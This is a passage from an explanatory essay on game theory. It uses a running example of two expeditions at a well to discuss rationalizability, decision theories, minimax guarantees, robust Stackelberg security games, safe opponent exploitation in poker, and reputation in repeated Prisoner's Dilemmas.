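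Tarsney concludes that an observer often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about the agent's aims. He thinks power predicts more when the agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A's problem is harder than in that case, because sharing the well may give B a trading partner, while seizing it gives B more water. Each option gives B something the other doesn't, so A can't tell which gives B more power without knowing something about what B wants.

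### When the values are known

Even if A knows B's values, rationality may leave several possibilities open, as it does in the second game at the well. To find out how much common knowledge of rationality does rule out, A can eliminate actions round by round. Suppose B can also leave, and A can unpack its whole camp on the assumption that B will go:

| | B shares | B seizes | B leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
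| **A shares** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 | 5, 1 |
| **A seizes** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 | 5, 1 |
| **A unpacks** | 1, 3 | 0, 4 | 6, 1 |

Whatever A does, B gets 1 by leaving and at least 2 by seizing, so a rational B never leaves. Unpacking is A's best response only if A thinks B is very likely to leave. If A knows that B is rational, A can rule out B leaving, and seizing then beats unpacking in both remaining columns. This leaves the second game at the well, where no more options can be eliminated this way.

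In 1984 the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently named the actions that survive this process *rationalizable*. A player can justify such an action by a belief that the other player will choose among actions that can be justified in the same way, and so on without end. These beliefs may be false. Zambrano (2004), in *An Impossible Trinity for Interactive Epistemology*, uses a game in which Ann and Bob get 3 each if both choose C, 1 each if both choose D and nothing if they differ. If Ann thinks Bob has a two-thirds chance of choosing C, she expects 2 from C and 1/3 from D, so she chooses C. If Bob thinks Ann has only a one-in-five chance of choosing C, he expects 0.6 from C and 0.8 from D, so he chooses D. Both have acted rationally, but they get nothing because their choices differ.

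Zambrano argues that Ann and Bob generally could not reason their way to an equilibrium by thinking harder. He imagines two competing firms, each of which assumes that the other will produce a fixed amount, whatever the other believes. A firm that maximizes profit adjusts its output to what it expects of its rival, so if both firms are rational, both assumptions are false. If each firm instead allows for a rival that adjusts in this way, its own best output depends on what it thinks the rival thinks, and this decision rule is again more complicated than any the rival considers possible. Zambrano proves that the problem arises in a large set of games, provided that the players consider a wide enough range of decision rules and could in principle predict one another's choices. The two firms may still reach an equilibrium, but each would be wrong about how the other chose its output.

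### A move that should never happen

The economist James Miller devised a small game in which it is hard to say even what a rational player should believe. Player One chooses A, B or C. If One chooses A, the game ends. Otherwise Player Two learns only that One did not choose A, and then chooses X or Y. One's payoff comes first:

| | Two chooses X | Two chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **One chooses A** (Two never moves) | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
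| **One chooses B** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **One chooses C** | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |

The players meet once and cannot communicate. All of this is common knowledge, and so is their rationality. One will not choose B, because A always gives more. So if Two gets to move, One must have chosen C, and Two does best with X. One foresees this, expects 0 from C and chooses A.

The standard equilibrium analysis gives the same result. C is worth 6 to One if Two picks Y and 0 if Two picks X, so One is content with A as long as Two would pick X with a probability of at least one half. One never chooses C in equilibrium. If One sometimes did, Two would know that One had chosen C whenever Two got to move, and would always answer with X.

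Miller objects that if this reasoning is correct, Two should never get to move. If Two does, One has made a choice that, according to the theory, a rational player would not make. Two had concluded that One would never choose B, and from this that One would never choose C. Since one of those conclusions is now false, Miller sees no reason for Two to keep trusting the conclusion about B just because its proof has fewer steps. One can't rule out C without knowing what Two would believe on getting the move, and the theory gives Two no basis for a belief. Miller concludes that the game has no solution.

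Two could distinguish between B and C, because B is a bad choice whatever One expects, whereas C is a good choice if One thinks Two will probably pick Y. Two could then decide that One is rational but has misjudged Two. This keeps the assumption that One is rational, drops the assumption that One's rationality is common knowledge, and leads Two back to X. However, the definition of a rational agent does not require this, and Two could equally drop the assumption that One's payoffs are the ones in the table. Round-by-round elimination does not settle the game either. Once B is eliminated, a Two who is certain that One picks A gets 0 from both X and Y, so Y survives. C then survives too, because it is the best response to Y.

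Game theorists often deal with supposedly impossible moves by assuming that players occasionally make mistakes, as if their hands trembled, an approach the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975. Suppose One chooses B by accident once in a thousand games, and C by accident equally often. If One never chose C on purpose, Two would think B and C equally likely after getting the move. Y would then be worth 1 to Two and X only 0.5, so Two would choose Y. But then One would want to choose C to get the 6. The players reach a balance when One chooses C on purpose just often enough to make it twice as likely as B, and Two tosses a fair coin to choose between X and Y. One then chooses A in 997 games out of 1,000, and that share approaches 100% as mistakes become rarer.

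This gives Two a reasonable belief and confirms that One should choose A. Two's best choice still depends on which mistakes One tends to make. If One mistakenly chooses C three times as often as B, X is better for Two. If worse mistakes are much rarer than milder ones, Two has to choose X two-thirds of the time, because B and C are equally bad for One only at that frequency. Assuming rationality was attractive because it seemed to remove the need for a theory of the other agent's errors, but Two needs such a theory here.

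The trembling-hand explanation is also less convincing when the players are strangers. If there is a one in a hundred chance that One's values make B its favourite action, this is ten times as likely as an accidental B in the example. Two should then suspect unfamiliar values more than a slip if it gets the move.

### Rival theories of rational choice

Two agents with the same values and information can also disagree about how a rational agent should use them. Under *causal decision theory*, agents should weigh each outcome by how likely their act is to cause it, while under *evidential decision theory*, they should weigh it by how likely it is given that they perform the act. The two theories usually lead to the same choice, but they can lead to different ones when an agent's choice is evidence of something it doesn't affect.

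The Prisoner's Dilemma at the well is such a case if A and B think alike. Suppose A believes that B will make the same choice as A with probability m. For an evidentialist, sharing is worth 3m and seizing is worth m + 4(1 − m), or 4 − 3m, so sharing is better if m is above two thirds. A causalist seizes even if m is 99 per cent, because A's choice does not affect B's and seizing gives A 1 more whatever B does.

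Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a larger dilemma, based on one that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published in 1983. Twenty people receive the same letter and have to reply without consulting one another. A participant who cooperates gives each of the other 19 people $2, and one who defects gets $5 for herself. Each wants only to get as much money as she can. If everyone cooperates, they receive $38 each, and if everyone defects, they receive $5 each. A lone defector would get $43, and a lone cooperator would get nothing. Whatever the others do, a participant gets $5 more by defecting than by cooperating.

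Hofstadter thought that rational participants should cooperate. Since they all face the same problem, they will all reach the same answer, so each should choose the answer that would be best if everyone gave it. He called this *superrationality*. Unlike the Kantian argument for cooperating, it requires no concern for anyone else. The correlation between participants' choices doesn't have to be perfect for an evidentialist to cooperate. If a participant's own cooperation raises her estimate of each other person's chance of cooperating by 20 percentage points, it raises her expected payment by 0.2 × $38, or $7.60, which is more than the $5 she gives up. She breaks even at an increase of about 13 points.

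Superrationality is easiest to accept when the participants are exact copies in identical circumstances, though causalists reject it even then. A and B have the further difficulty of knowing how similar their thinking is. Knowing that both are rational isn't enough, because B may be a causalist or may think A is one. Oesterheld argues that superrationality has few implications for dealings between people on Earth, because they usually have other evidence about one another that matters more than the evidence from their own choices.

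Agents can disagree about planning as well. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only paperclips, and people who have analysed her program have predicted whether she will later hand over one paperclip. If they predicted that she would, they have already given her 100. Sia knows they are never wrong. Before the later choice, she can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. If Sia is an evidentialist and doesn't know the prediction, she will hand over the one paperclip, since doing so is evidence that she has the 100. Once she knows the prediction, she won't, because she would only lose a paperclip.

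On the orthodox view of planning, Sia should expect her future self to do whatever seems best at the time. She therefore pays 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction and ends up with 9. On the rival view, which philosophers call *resolute choice*, she should pick the best plan at the start and stick to it. She then keeps the 90 paperclips, hears the prediction, still hands over one paperclip, and ends up with 99. Unless Sia can hold herself to a plan, she will pay heavily to avoid information, which writers on instrumental convergence often list among the things that almost any agent would want.

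## When does the assumption protect the person who makes it?

As a precaution, expedition A might assume that B is rational, even if the assumption does little to help A predict what B will do. This works in games where a plan that is good enough for a flawless opponent is also good enough for a clumsy one, but in other games that reasoning is badly wrong.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern raised this problem in the founding text of game theory, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They asked what happens to people who follow a theory of rational conduct when others do not. The theory's advice is questionable if the others gain by ignoring it, and especially if its followers lose. They concluded that a complete theory has to cover every situation, including those in which other people behave irrationally by the theory's standards.

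### Games of pure conflict

A game is *zero-sum* if one player always loses exactly what the other wins, so that their payoffs add up to zero. In 1928 von Neumann proved the *minimax theorem* for games of this kind with two players and a finite number of actions. Let u(x, y) be A's expected payoff when A plays strategy x and B plays strategy y, where either strategy may be random. The theorem is that

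max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)).

The left side is the most A can secure if B learns A's strategy before choosing its own. The right side is what A gets if B has to reveal its strategy first. Since the two are equal, A loses nothing by letting B see its strategy, as long as B can't see which move A's randomization picks. This common amount is called the *value* of the game.

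When A's and B's payoffs add up to zero, an equilibrium strategy guarantees A at least the value of the game against any opponent. In equilibrium, B can't raise its own payoff by switching strategies, so it can't lower A's. If B panics, misunderstands the rules or plays at random, A's expected payoff stays the same or goes up. A can still lose a particular round through bad luck, since the guarantee covers only the average.

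This protection can mean giving up points against an opponent who plays badly. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time, and the game's value is 0. Suppose B plays rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. A's equilibrium strategy earns 0 on average against B, as it does against everyone. Always playing paper would earn an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 a round, or 25 points over a hundred rounds.

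To win those points, A has to give up its guarantee. If B noticed what A was doing, B would switch to scissors and win every round. Always playing paper is better for A than playing the equilibrium strategy only if A thinks there is less than a one in five chance that B will always play scissors. Game theorists measure the risk by a strategy's *exploitability*, which is how much more than the game's value an opponent could win by playing a best response to it. Exploitability is 1 for always playing paper and 0 for the equilibrium strategy.

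A can also compromise, and some compromises earn more than others at the same exploitability. If A plays paper in a third of the rounds and follows the equilibrium in the rest, its exploitability is one third and it earns about 0.083 a round. If A plays paper two-thirds of the time and rock one third, its exploitability is the same but it earns about 0.167 a round. The second strategy earns more because it never plays scissors, which loses to B's favourite move.

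The guarantee also requires that there be only two players. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. The payoffs always add up to zero, and if everyone tosses a fair coin, they are in equilibrium and each expects 0. But if two of them start showing heads every time, the third, who sticks to the equilibrium strategy of tossing, pays out 2 in half the rounds and so loses 1 a round on average. This kind of case worried von Neumann and Morgenstern.

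### When interests only partly conflict

Neither version of the encounter at the well is zero-sum, since both expeditions do better if both share than if both seize. In games like these, planning for a rational B can leave A with no protection at all. Consider this one, with A's payoff first:

| | B plays Left | B plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays Top** | 10, 1 | −1000, 0 |
| **A plays Bottom** | 9, 1 | 9, 0 |

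Right is dominated for B, so if A trusts B to be rational, A expects Left and plays Top, which gives A 10 instead of 9. Top and Left are also the only equilibrium. But if B plays Right with probability q, Top is worth 10(1 − q) − 1000q, or 10 − 1010q, which is more than 9 only when q is below 1 in 1010. If B plays Right by mistake just once in a thousand games, Top is worth 8.99 on average, less than the 9 A could get by not playing it.

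A would find it very hard to establish that B is reliable enough. Even if A had watched 3,000 agents just like B and never seen one play Right, A would be slightly less than 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 1010. B might also play Right on purpose, because its payoffs differ from the ones A wrote down or because it is carrying out a threat.

The more perfectly B pursues its own interests, the more certain it is to play Left, so a perfectly rational B is the safest opponent A could face in this game. Assuming a cleverer B therefore doesn't help A see the danger of playing Top. To protect itself, A has to plan for a B that wants A to do as badly as possible. Such a B would answer Top with Right, even though this lowers B's own payoff by 1. A's maximin strategy is therefore Bottom, which gives A 9 whatever B does, and A gives up at most 1 by playing it.

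Caution costs more when A and B could gain by cooperating. In the game known as the *stag hunt*, two hunters who work together catch a stag, which is worth 4 to each of them. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, and one who settles for a hare gets 3:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The worst result of hunting stag is 0 and the worst result of hunting hare is 3, so a maximin player hunts hare. Two such players get 3 each when they could have had 4. If A thinks B is more than 75 per cent likely to hunt stag, A expects to do better by hunting stag too. At 95 per cent, A expects 3.8 from hunting stag, which is 0.8 more than it gets from hunting hare. As at the well, A's caution can also be self-fulfilling, because B does better to hunt hare if it expects A to.

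Treating B as an enemy justifies this caution only if B would accept 3 instead of 4 just to hurt A when A hunts stag. If B hunts hare, the more likely reason is that it doubts A will hunt stag. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, raise a similar concern about designing artificial agents. Researchers have developed methods for dealing with other agents mostly in adversarial settings, and these methods may be a poor fit when the other agent is irrational and the aim is to cooperate with it.

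Assuming that B is a perfect enemy is therefore different from assuming that B perfectly pursues its own interests. In a two-player zero-sum game, both assumptions lead to the same precautions, because B can help itself only by hurting A. In other games, only the assumption of an enemy gives A a guarantee, and that guarantee may be worth much less than A could reasonably hope for. The worst case may also be worse than A calculated if A's table leaves out something B can do or misjudges what an outcome is worth to A.

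### Guarding against attackers who make mistakes

Security planners have had to choose between these assumptions in practice. Airport police cannot guard every terminal at once, so they randomize their patrols, and an attacker can watch the patrols before deciding where to strike. Game theorists model this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) reports that Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling security staff with a system based on such games in August 2007, and that the US Federal Air Marshals followed in October 2009.

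Pita and colleagues introduce the idea with a small game, in which the leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays b** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader plays a, which is always better for it, the follower plays c, and the leader gets 2. If the leader can instead commit to tossing a fair coin between a and b, the follower prefers d, which gives it an average of 1 rather than the 0.5 it would get from c, and the leader gets an average of 3.5.

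The leader can do better still by raising the probability of a, up to two-thirds, where the follower is indifferent between c and d. The standard solution uses exactly two-thirds and assumes that the follower will break the tie in the leader's favour by choosing d, which gives the leader about 3.67. If the follower chooses c instead, the leader gets only 1.67, less than the 2 it could have guaranteed by always playing a. Playing a 60 per cent of the time gives up very little, since the leader still gets 3.6 from a rational follower, who would now lose 0.2 by choosing c.

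Pita and colleagues tested how people respond to such schedules in 2,960 games with 218 players. Each player saw eight doors and tried to choose an unguarded one. Points were worth 15 cents each. They used four sets of payoffs and varied how much of the guards' schedule players could observe beforehand, from none to all of it.

They compared several ways of scheduling the guards. DOBSS, the method in use at the airport, assumes a flawless attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favour. MAXIMIN allows for an attacker who may choose any door. The researchers' own method, COBRA, allows for an attacker who may settle for any door that is nearly as good as the best one. It can also allow for people's tendency to suppose, when they have seen little of the schedule, that all the doors are equally well guarded. For the first set of payoffs, the defender's expected rewards were as follows:

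| Method | Reward if the attacker behaves as assumed | Reward if the attacker picks the worst door for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| DOBSS | 0.39 | −5 |
| COBRA (near-best choices only) | −0.36 | −4.58 |
| MAXIMIN | at least −1.63 | −1.63 |

DOBSS plans for a perfect attacker, but when players could observe the whole schedule, only 12.5 per cent of them chose the door it predicted, and the defender averaged −2.19. The most cautious plan, MAXIMIN, would have done better, earning at least −1.63 whatever doors they chose. The best version of COBRA averaged −0.33, although its worst possible result was −5, the same as DOBSS's.

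Under one set of payoffs, the players' mistakes did less harm to the defender, and DOBSS beat all the other methods when players could see the full schedule. A retuned COBRA later did better with 40 new players. Another set of payoffs made the game zero-sum, so DOBSS and MAXIMIN produced the same schedule, as the minimax theorem implies.

COBRA protects the defender only when the attacker's choice is close to the best one available. Pita, John and colleagues (2012) point out in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* that an attacker who makes a bigger mistake can still do any amount of damage. Their method, MATCH, limits the defender's loss from a mistake to a fixed proportion of the attacker's loss. If that proportion is one half and the attacker loses 2, the defender can lose no more than 1. This makes large mistakes tolerable without guarding equally against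 every possible choice, and the planner doesn't need a theory of why attackers make mistakes.

The main alternative to MATCH, a model of human error called *quantal response*, does need such a theory. It assumes that attackers choose better targets more often but not always, and the planner has to estimate how error-prone they are. In an experiment with 363 people and 104 different security settings, MATCH did at least as well as a quantal-response schedule in over 90 per cent of the settings. A refined quantal-response model then beat MATCH in an experiment with 547 people. The refined model assumed that attackers judge a target by a weighted sum of several features they can see (*Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, 2016).

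### Why the perfect attacker is not always the worst

In computer security, a defender's results can depend on how an attacker is assumed to choose between equally attractive targets. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, simulated attacks on small networks whose defender sets up decoys to trap intruders, with target values based on real software flaws. One network had three copies of a vulnerable server and two copies of a vulnerable gateway. In the standard solution, all five were equally attractive to the attacker, who was assumed to choose one that suited the defender. The defender's predicted payoff was −76.92, but simulated attackers with any tendency to err spread their attacks evenly over the five, which lowered the payoff to about −77.4.

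Half a point is a small loss, but the loss can be much larger. When the researchers valued the same network's targets by an older scoring system, the standard solution left nine targets tied. It was expected to yield −63.1 but yielded about −80.

A plan that allowed for some error avoided part of this loss. It mostly covered the same targets as the standard plan with slightly different probabilities, although Rahman and colleagues had expected it to work by spreading decoys over more targets. It did better than the standard plan in all 144 comparisons, including those where the planner had badly misjudged how error-prone the attacker was. In the game for which they report every comparison, its advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 points, less than 1 per cent of the total.

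They then kept one such plan fixed and tried it against 18 kinds of attacker, many of which made kinds of error it did not allow for. It won against 12, including one that broke every near-tie in the way that hurt the defender most, and effectively tied in two comparisons. It lost the other four by 0.12 to 0.24 points, to attackers that concentrated on the one target the standard model predicted. No people took part, so these results show how sensitive the standard plan is to error but not how actual intruders behave.

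Rahman and colleagues also found that the most damaging attacker was a moderately confused one. In a smaller network, they worked out the defender's best plan for each level of attacker error, assuming the defender knew that level. The defender could get −48.94 against a flawless attacker and −47.34 against one that chose almost at random, but only −51.19 against one in between. This could not happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where a flawless opponent is always at least as bad as any other. Here the attacker wants things that the defender minds losing less. The defender can use those wants to steer a rational attacker, but a confused one is harder to steer and still dangerous.

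People may also change how they choose as they gain experience. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticizes earlier models for ignoring how attackers adapt after a success or a failure. A defender who relies on an attacker's old mistakes may then be worse off than one who never noticed them.

### Profiting from weak players in poker

Researchers have studied this danger closely in two-player poker, a zero-sum game. A program that plays an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, but it may win very little from a weak player. A best response to the weak player wins the most, but *StratFormer* (2026) explains that it can become highly exploitable if the program's model of that player is wrong.

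In 2007, Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise called a *restricted Nash response*, which *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes and builds on. The program solves an altered version of the game in which, with probability p, the opponent must play as the program's model predicts, and otherwise it can play however it likes. At p = 0 the solution is the ordinary equilibrium, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

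For example, against the B that plays rock half the time, A's restricted response is to play all three moves equally often if p is below two-thirds. If p is between two-thirds and eight-ninths, A plays paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third, the better of the two compromises described earlier. Above eight-ninths, A always plays paper. Changing p thus adjusts how much a program relies on its model, but the value of p still has to be chosen. In 2015 Ganzfried and Sandholm studied strategies with an explicit allowance for risk that depends on the program's model of its opponent and the history of the match.

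Li and Huang set a fixed limit on how much their program can expect to lose. The program counts how often the opponent takes each action in each kind of situation. It treats a difference from equilibrium play as real only when the evidence is strong enough, and then assumes the smallest difference consistent with that evidence. From this it builds a model of the opponent and computes restricted responses for several values of p. Before using any of these strategies, it calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and rejects the strategy if that amount is over the limit. Because this check doesn't use the model, a mistake about the opponent may reduce the program's winnings but cannot push its expected loss over the limit.

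They tested the method in Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker game with six cards, against 24 scripted opponents. Each match lasted 800 hands, and they repeated it ten times. The table gives average gains over the last fifth of the hands, in chips per hand, with the limit set at 0.15:

| Strategy | Gain over equilibrium play | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
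| Half equilibrium, half best response to the model | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with a checked limit | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The best response wins by far the most, but it can be about as exploitable as any strategy in the game. Alternating between the equilibrium strategy and the best response earns slightly more than the checked method, but carries more than 13 times the risk.

The limit mattered most against opponents that adapted. One played badly at first to lure the program away from equilibrium, then switched to a best response. The program lost 0.009 chips a hand to this opponent with the limit in place and 1.25 without it. Another opponent played a best response from the start, and without the limit the program lost 1.79 chips a hand to it. Li and Huang audited 36,000 hands against adaptive opponents in three games and found none in which the expected loss exceeded the calculated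 bound by more than a small allowance for rounding in the solver.

Other programs learn to exploit weak play without such a check. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker program against a varied pool of weak opponents and let it use information from earlier hands. It won more from weak players, including kinds it had not met in training, and did no worse against opponents playing an equilibrium strategy. The equilibrium result doesn't show that the program is safe, because an equilibrium opponent doesn't adapt to exploit mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses paper still breaks even on average against such an opponent. A test of safety needs an opponent that looks for weaknesses, as in Li and Huang's audit.

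Such a guarantee also makes a program slow to exploit small mistakes. If an opponent takes some action 28 per cent of the time when it should take it 10 per cent of the time, Li and Huang estimate that their program needs around a thousand observations of the relevant situation to be sure of the mistake. A match of 800 hands provides only tens of these observations. Of 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread over many decisions, the program found something to exploit in one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of the game, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.3 chips a hand to a perfect exploiter. The program won nothing extra from any of them in 800 hands, because the situations in which they blundered came up too rarely.

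Expedition A has even less evidence to use, since it meets B only once. Li and Huang's program can wait for evidence because it starts from an equilibrium strategy, which is safe in two-player poker. At the well, A's nearest equivalent is its maximin strategy, which is to seize in both payoff tables. In the second table this guarantees A at least 2, but A gives up the chance of getting 5 until it has some reason to think the probability that B will share is above two-thirds.

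## What if the other agent may be irrational, or gains by seeming so?

If expeditions A and B return to the well every season, each can learn from the other's past moves and choose its own moves with regard to what the other will learn from them. A slight doubt about whether B is rational may then change what both do, even if B is perfectly rational.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma with a known end

Suppose both expeditions know they will meet exactly ten times. Each meeting is a Prisoner's Dilemma, this time with the payoffs below, and each expedition wants the highest total over all ten meetings.

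| | B shares | B seizes |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 1, 1 | −0.2, 1.5 |
| **A seizes** | 1.5, −0.2 | 0, 0 |

At the tenth meeting, seizing is better whatever the other side does, and the other side will have no later chance to retaliate, so both seize. At the ninth, both know that sharing can't change what will happen at the tenth, so they seize then too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth meeting and all the way back to the first. Both expeditions end up with nothing, when each could have had 10.

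Each step back requires A to know more about B. At the ninth meeting, A has to know that B is rational. At the eighth, A has to know that B knows that A is rational. The full argument needs a long chain of such knowledge, which common knowledge of rationality supplies.

People often do not play this way. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, point out that in many experiments both players cooperate for at least some time and earn more than the theory predicts. They explain this with a model in which A is certainly rational but thinks there is a small probability p that B can only play *tit-for-tat*. A tit-for-tat player shares at the first meeting and then copies A's previous move each time.

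With only two meetings, A seizes at the second because nothing follows it. A rational B can't influence that, so it seizes both times. A's totals are then:

| | B plays tit-for-tat | B is rational |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares, then seizes** | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | −0.2 + 0 = −0.2 |
| **A seizes both times** | 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Sharing first is worth 2.5p − 0.2(1 − p) and seizing first is worth 1.5p. A does better by sharing first if p is above one in six, and is indifferent at exactly one in six.

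With three meetings, a rational B may have a reason to pretend to be irrational. Suppose p is one half. If B shares at the first meeting, A still can't tell which kind of B it faces, and A will share at the second meeting for the reason just given. B can then seize for 1.5, bringing its total to 2.5. If B seized at the first meeting instead, it would get 1.5 but reveal that it is rational, and it would get nothing afterward. So B shares at the first meeting whether it is rational or not. A does too, because sharing then is worth 2.15 to it on average, while seizing is worth at most 2.05. The two expeditions therefore share at their first meeting even if both are rational.

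### Why a tiny doubt is enough in a long game

In a longer game, a smaller doubt about B's rationality is enough. Suppose p is one in a hundred and 1,000 meetings remain. Once it becomes common knowledge that B is rational, both sides seize until the end, so a rational B that gives itself away can gain at most 1.5. A can always share until B first seizes, and seize ever after. This earns A at least 1,000 against tit-for-tat and loses at most 0.2 against a rational B, for an expected value of at least 9.8. A's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well. A rational B that imitates tit-for-tat earns nearly as much as A does, and at least 7.89 by the proof in Kreps and colleagues. B keeps up the imitation because this is far more than the 1.5 it could gain by giving itself away.

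The number of meetings at which anyone seizes therefore has an upper limit that depends on p but not on the length of the game. With these payoffs and p at one in a hundred, both sides share at every meeting before about the last 380. In a game of 10,000 meetings, they share more than 96 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the players do not settle on an equilibrium when another would be better for one of them and no worse for the other. The true limit may be much lower, since the proof uses generous approximations.

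A and B can share even if A knows that B is rational, as long as B isn't sure that A knows. B will then imitate tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving A, and A will act as if deceived because it profits from the sharing. The same happens if B knows that A knows, as long as A isn't sure of that, and so on for higher levels of knowledge.

But only some doubts about B lead to sharing. If A suspects that B enjoys sharing with a partner who shares, and everyone knows that A has the ordinary payoffs, they still seize at every meeting. A will seize at the last meeting, so even a friendly B will seize then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier meeting in turn. If both sides have this suspicion about each other, they may share for a long time, but they may also seize throughout. A suspicion that B plays tit-for-tat works better because tit-for-tat responds to A's conduct from one meeting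 to the next. Kreps and colleagues note that B need not be reasoning badly to play tit-for-tat. B's values might make it the best strategy.

Even when nobody's rationality is in doubt, constant seizing is not always the only equilibrium. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of meetings makes cooperation possible.

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation theory in the laboratory. They varied whether people could build a reputation and people's beliefs about how likely their opponent was to be irrational or altruistic. They report that the responses strongly support the theory. This is some evidence that doubts about a partner affect how people cooperate, but A can't use it to decide which doubts to have about a stranger.

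### Choosing a convenient kind of irrationality

Tit-for-tat is only one way to be irrational. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) shows that theorists can get almost any outcome by assuming other kinds of irrationality. For two players, the result covers any average payoffs that they could achieve together and that give each player more than the lowest payoff the other can hold it to. In the game above, that minimum is 0, which each expedition can guarantee itself by always seizing. However small the probability of irrationality, some kind of irrational player makes those averages an approximate equilibrium outcome if the game is long enough.

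For example, suppose a theorist wants to predict that A will exploit B. In the predicted pattern, both share in two meetings out of three, and in the third A seizes while B shares. A would average about 1.17 points a meeting and B 0.6. The theorist supposes that each side has a one in a hundred chance of being an odd type that follows this pattern until someone breaks it and then seizes for ever. A rational B with 300 meetings left gets at most 1.5 points in all if it breaks the pattern. If it keeps to the pattern, it has a one in a hundred chance of collecting 180 points, and it risks losing only a few tenths of a point if A turns out to be rational and breaks the pattern. So B puts up with A seizing every third meeting. If the theorist had chosen an odd type that follows the reverse pattern, A would have put up with B seizing instead.

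This is a good reason to start with a rational B. If a theory can include any irrational type, at a probability too small for anyone to check, it can fit almost any behaviour in a long game and so predicts almost nothing. To limit this, Fudenberg and Maskin suggest judging a prediction by how plausible its irrational type is. Tit-for-tat does fairly well by that standard because it is simple and won a tournament of Prisoner's Dilemma strategies that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organized. A player set on letting A rob them every third time is much less plausible.

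However, the same results count against relying on the rational prediction. If it is common knowledge that A and B are rational, they seize at all 10,000 meetings, but a one per cent doubt is enough to make them share at most of them. A may decide that it has no grounds for choosing a particular irrational type, but it can't conclude that B is certainly rational, or that B knows for certain what A thinks.

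### Small differences in what players believe

Predictions can be just as fragile when everyone is rational and the only doubts are about payoffs. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) illustrates this with a game that Ariel Rubinstein devised in 1989. Two players each decide whether to attack. In ordinary conditions, each gets 0.4 if both attack, a lone attacker gets −0.6, and a player who doesn't attack gets 0. Attacking is worthwhile for a player who thinks the other is at least 60 per cent likely to attack.

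Now suppose that conditions are equally likely to be ordinary or bad, and that attacking in bad conditions always loses. Only Player One sees the conditions. If they are ordinary, Player One's computer automatically sends Player Two a message, Player Two's computer confirms it, Player One's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a one in two chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost.

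If Two hears nothing, there is a two-thirds chance that conditions are bad and One will stay at home, so Two stays at home. If One sends a message and hears nothing back, there is a two-thirds chance that the message never arrived and Two is staying at home, so One stays at home too. The same argument applies to every further message, so the players never attack, however many messages get through.

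In a second version of the game, excellent conditions, in which even a lone attacker gains 0.2, replace the bad ones. If Two hears nothing, it thinks that conditions are probably excellent and that One will attack, so it attacks. The same chain of reasoning then leads every player to attack. In both versions, a player who has sent or received ten messages knows that conditions are ordinary, knows that the other knows it, and so on for ten levels. That player's beliefs differ between the versions only at higher levels, yet a rational player must attack in the second version and must not attack in the first.

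Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this happens generally. If an action is rationalizable, that is, consistent with common knowledge of rationality, then a very slight change in beliefs can make it the only rationalizable action. Game theorists often narrow the possibilities by adding requirements, such as equilibrium, but predictions that depend on these can fail when the players' beliefs differ slightly from those in the model. A second paper, *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, extends the result to infinitely repeated games, where suitable small changes in beliefs can make any of Fudenberg and Maskin's outcomes the only rationalizable one.

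The proof assumes that for each action there are some conceivable payoffs that make it the best choice whatever the others do. This assumption suits strangers at a well, because A can't rule out that B has the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, which make seizing best whatever A does, or that B's religion requires it to share with travellers. Penta (2013) objects that the assumption relaxes everything the players commonly know about payoffs, which is more than is appropriate in many settings.

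If common knowledge of rationality leaves only one possible action, sufficiently small changes in beliefs do not affect that prediction. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, A can still expect a rational B with known payoffs to seize. In the second game at the well, sharing and seizing are both rationalizable, so assuming rationality does not give A such a firm prediction.

### Being unable to hear, calculate or yield

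A rational B gained by pretending to be a tit-for-tat player, and A gained too. But an agent may also want to seem irrational, or become irrational, to gain at the other side's expense.

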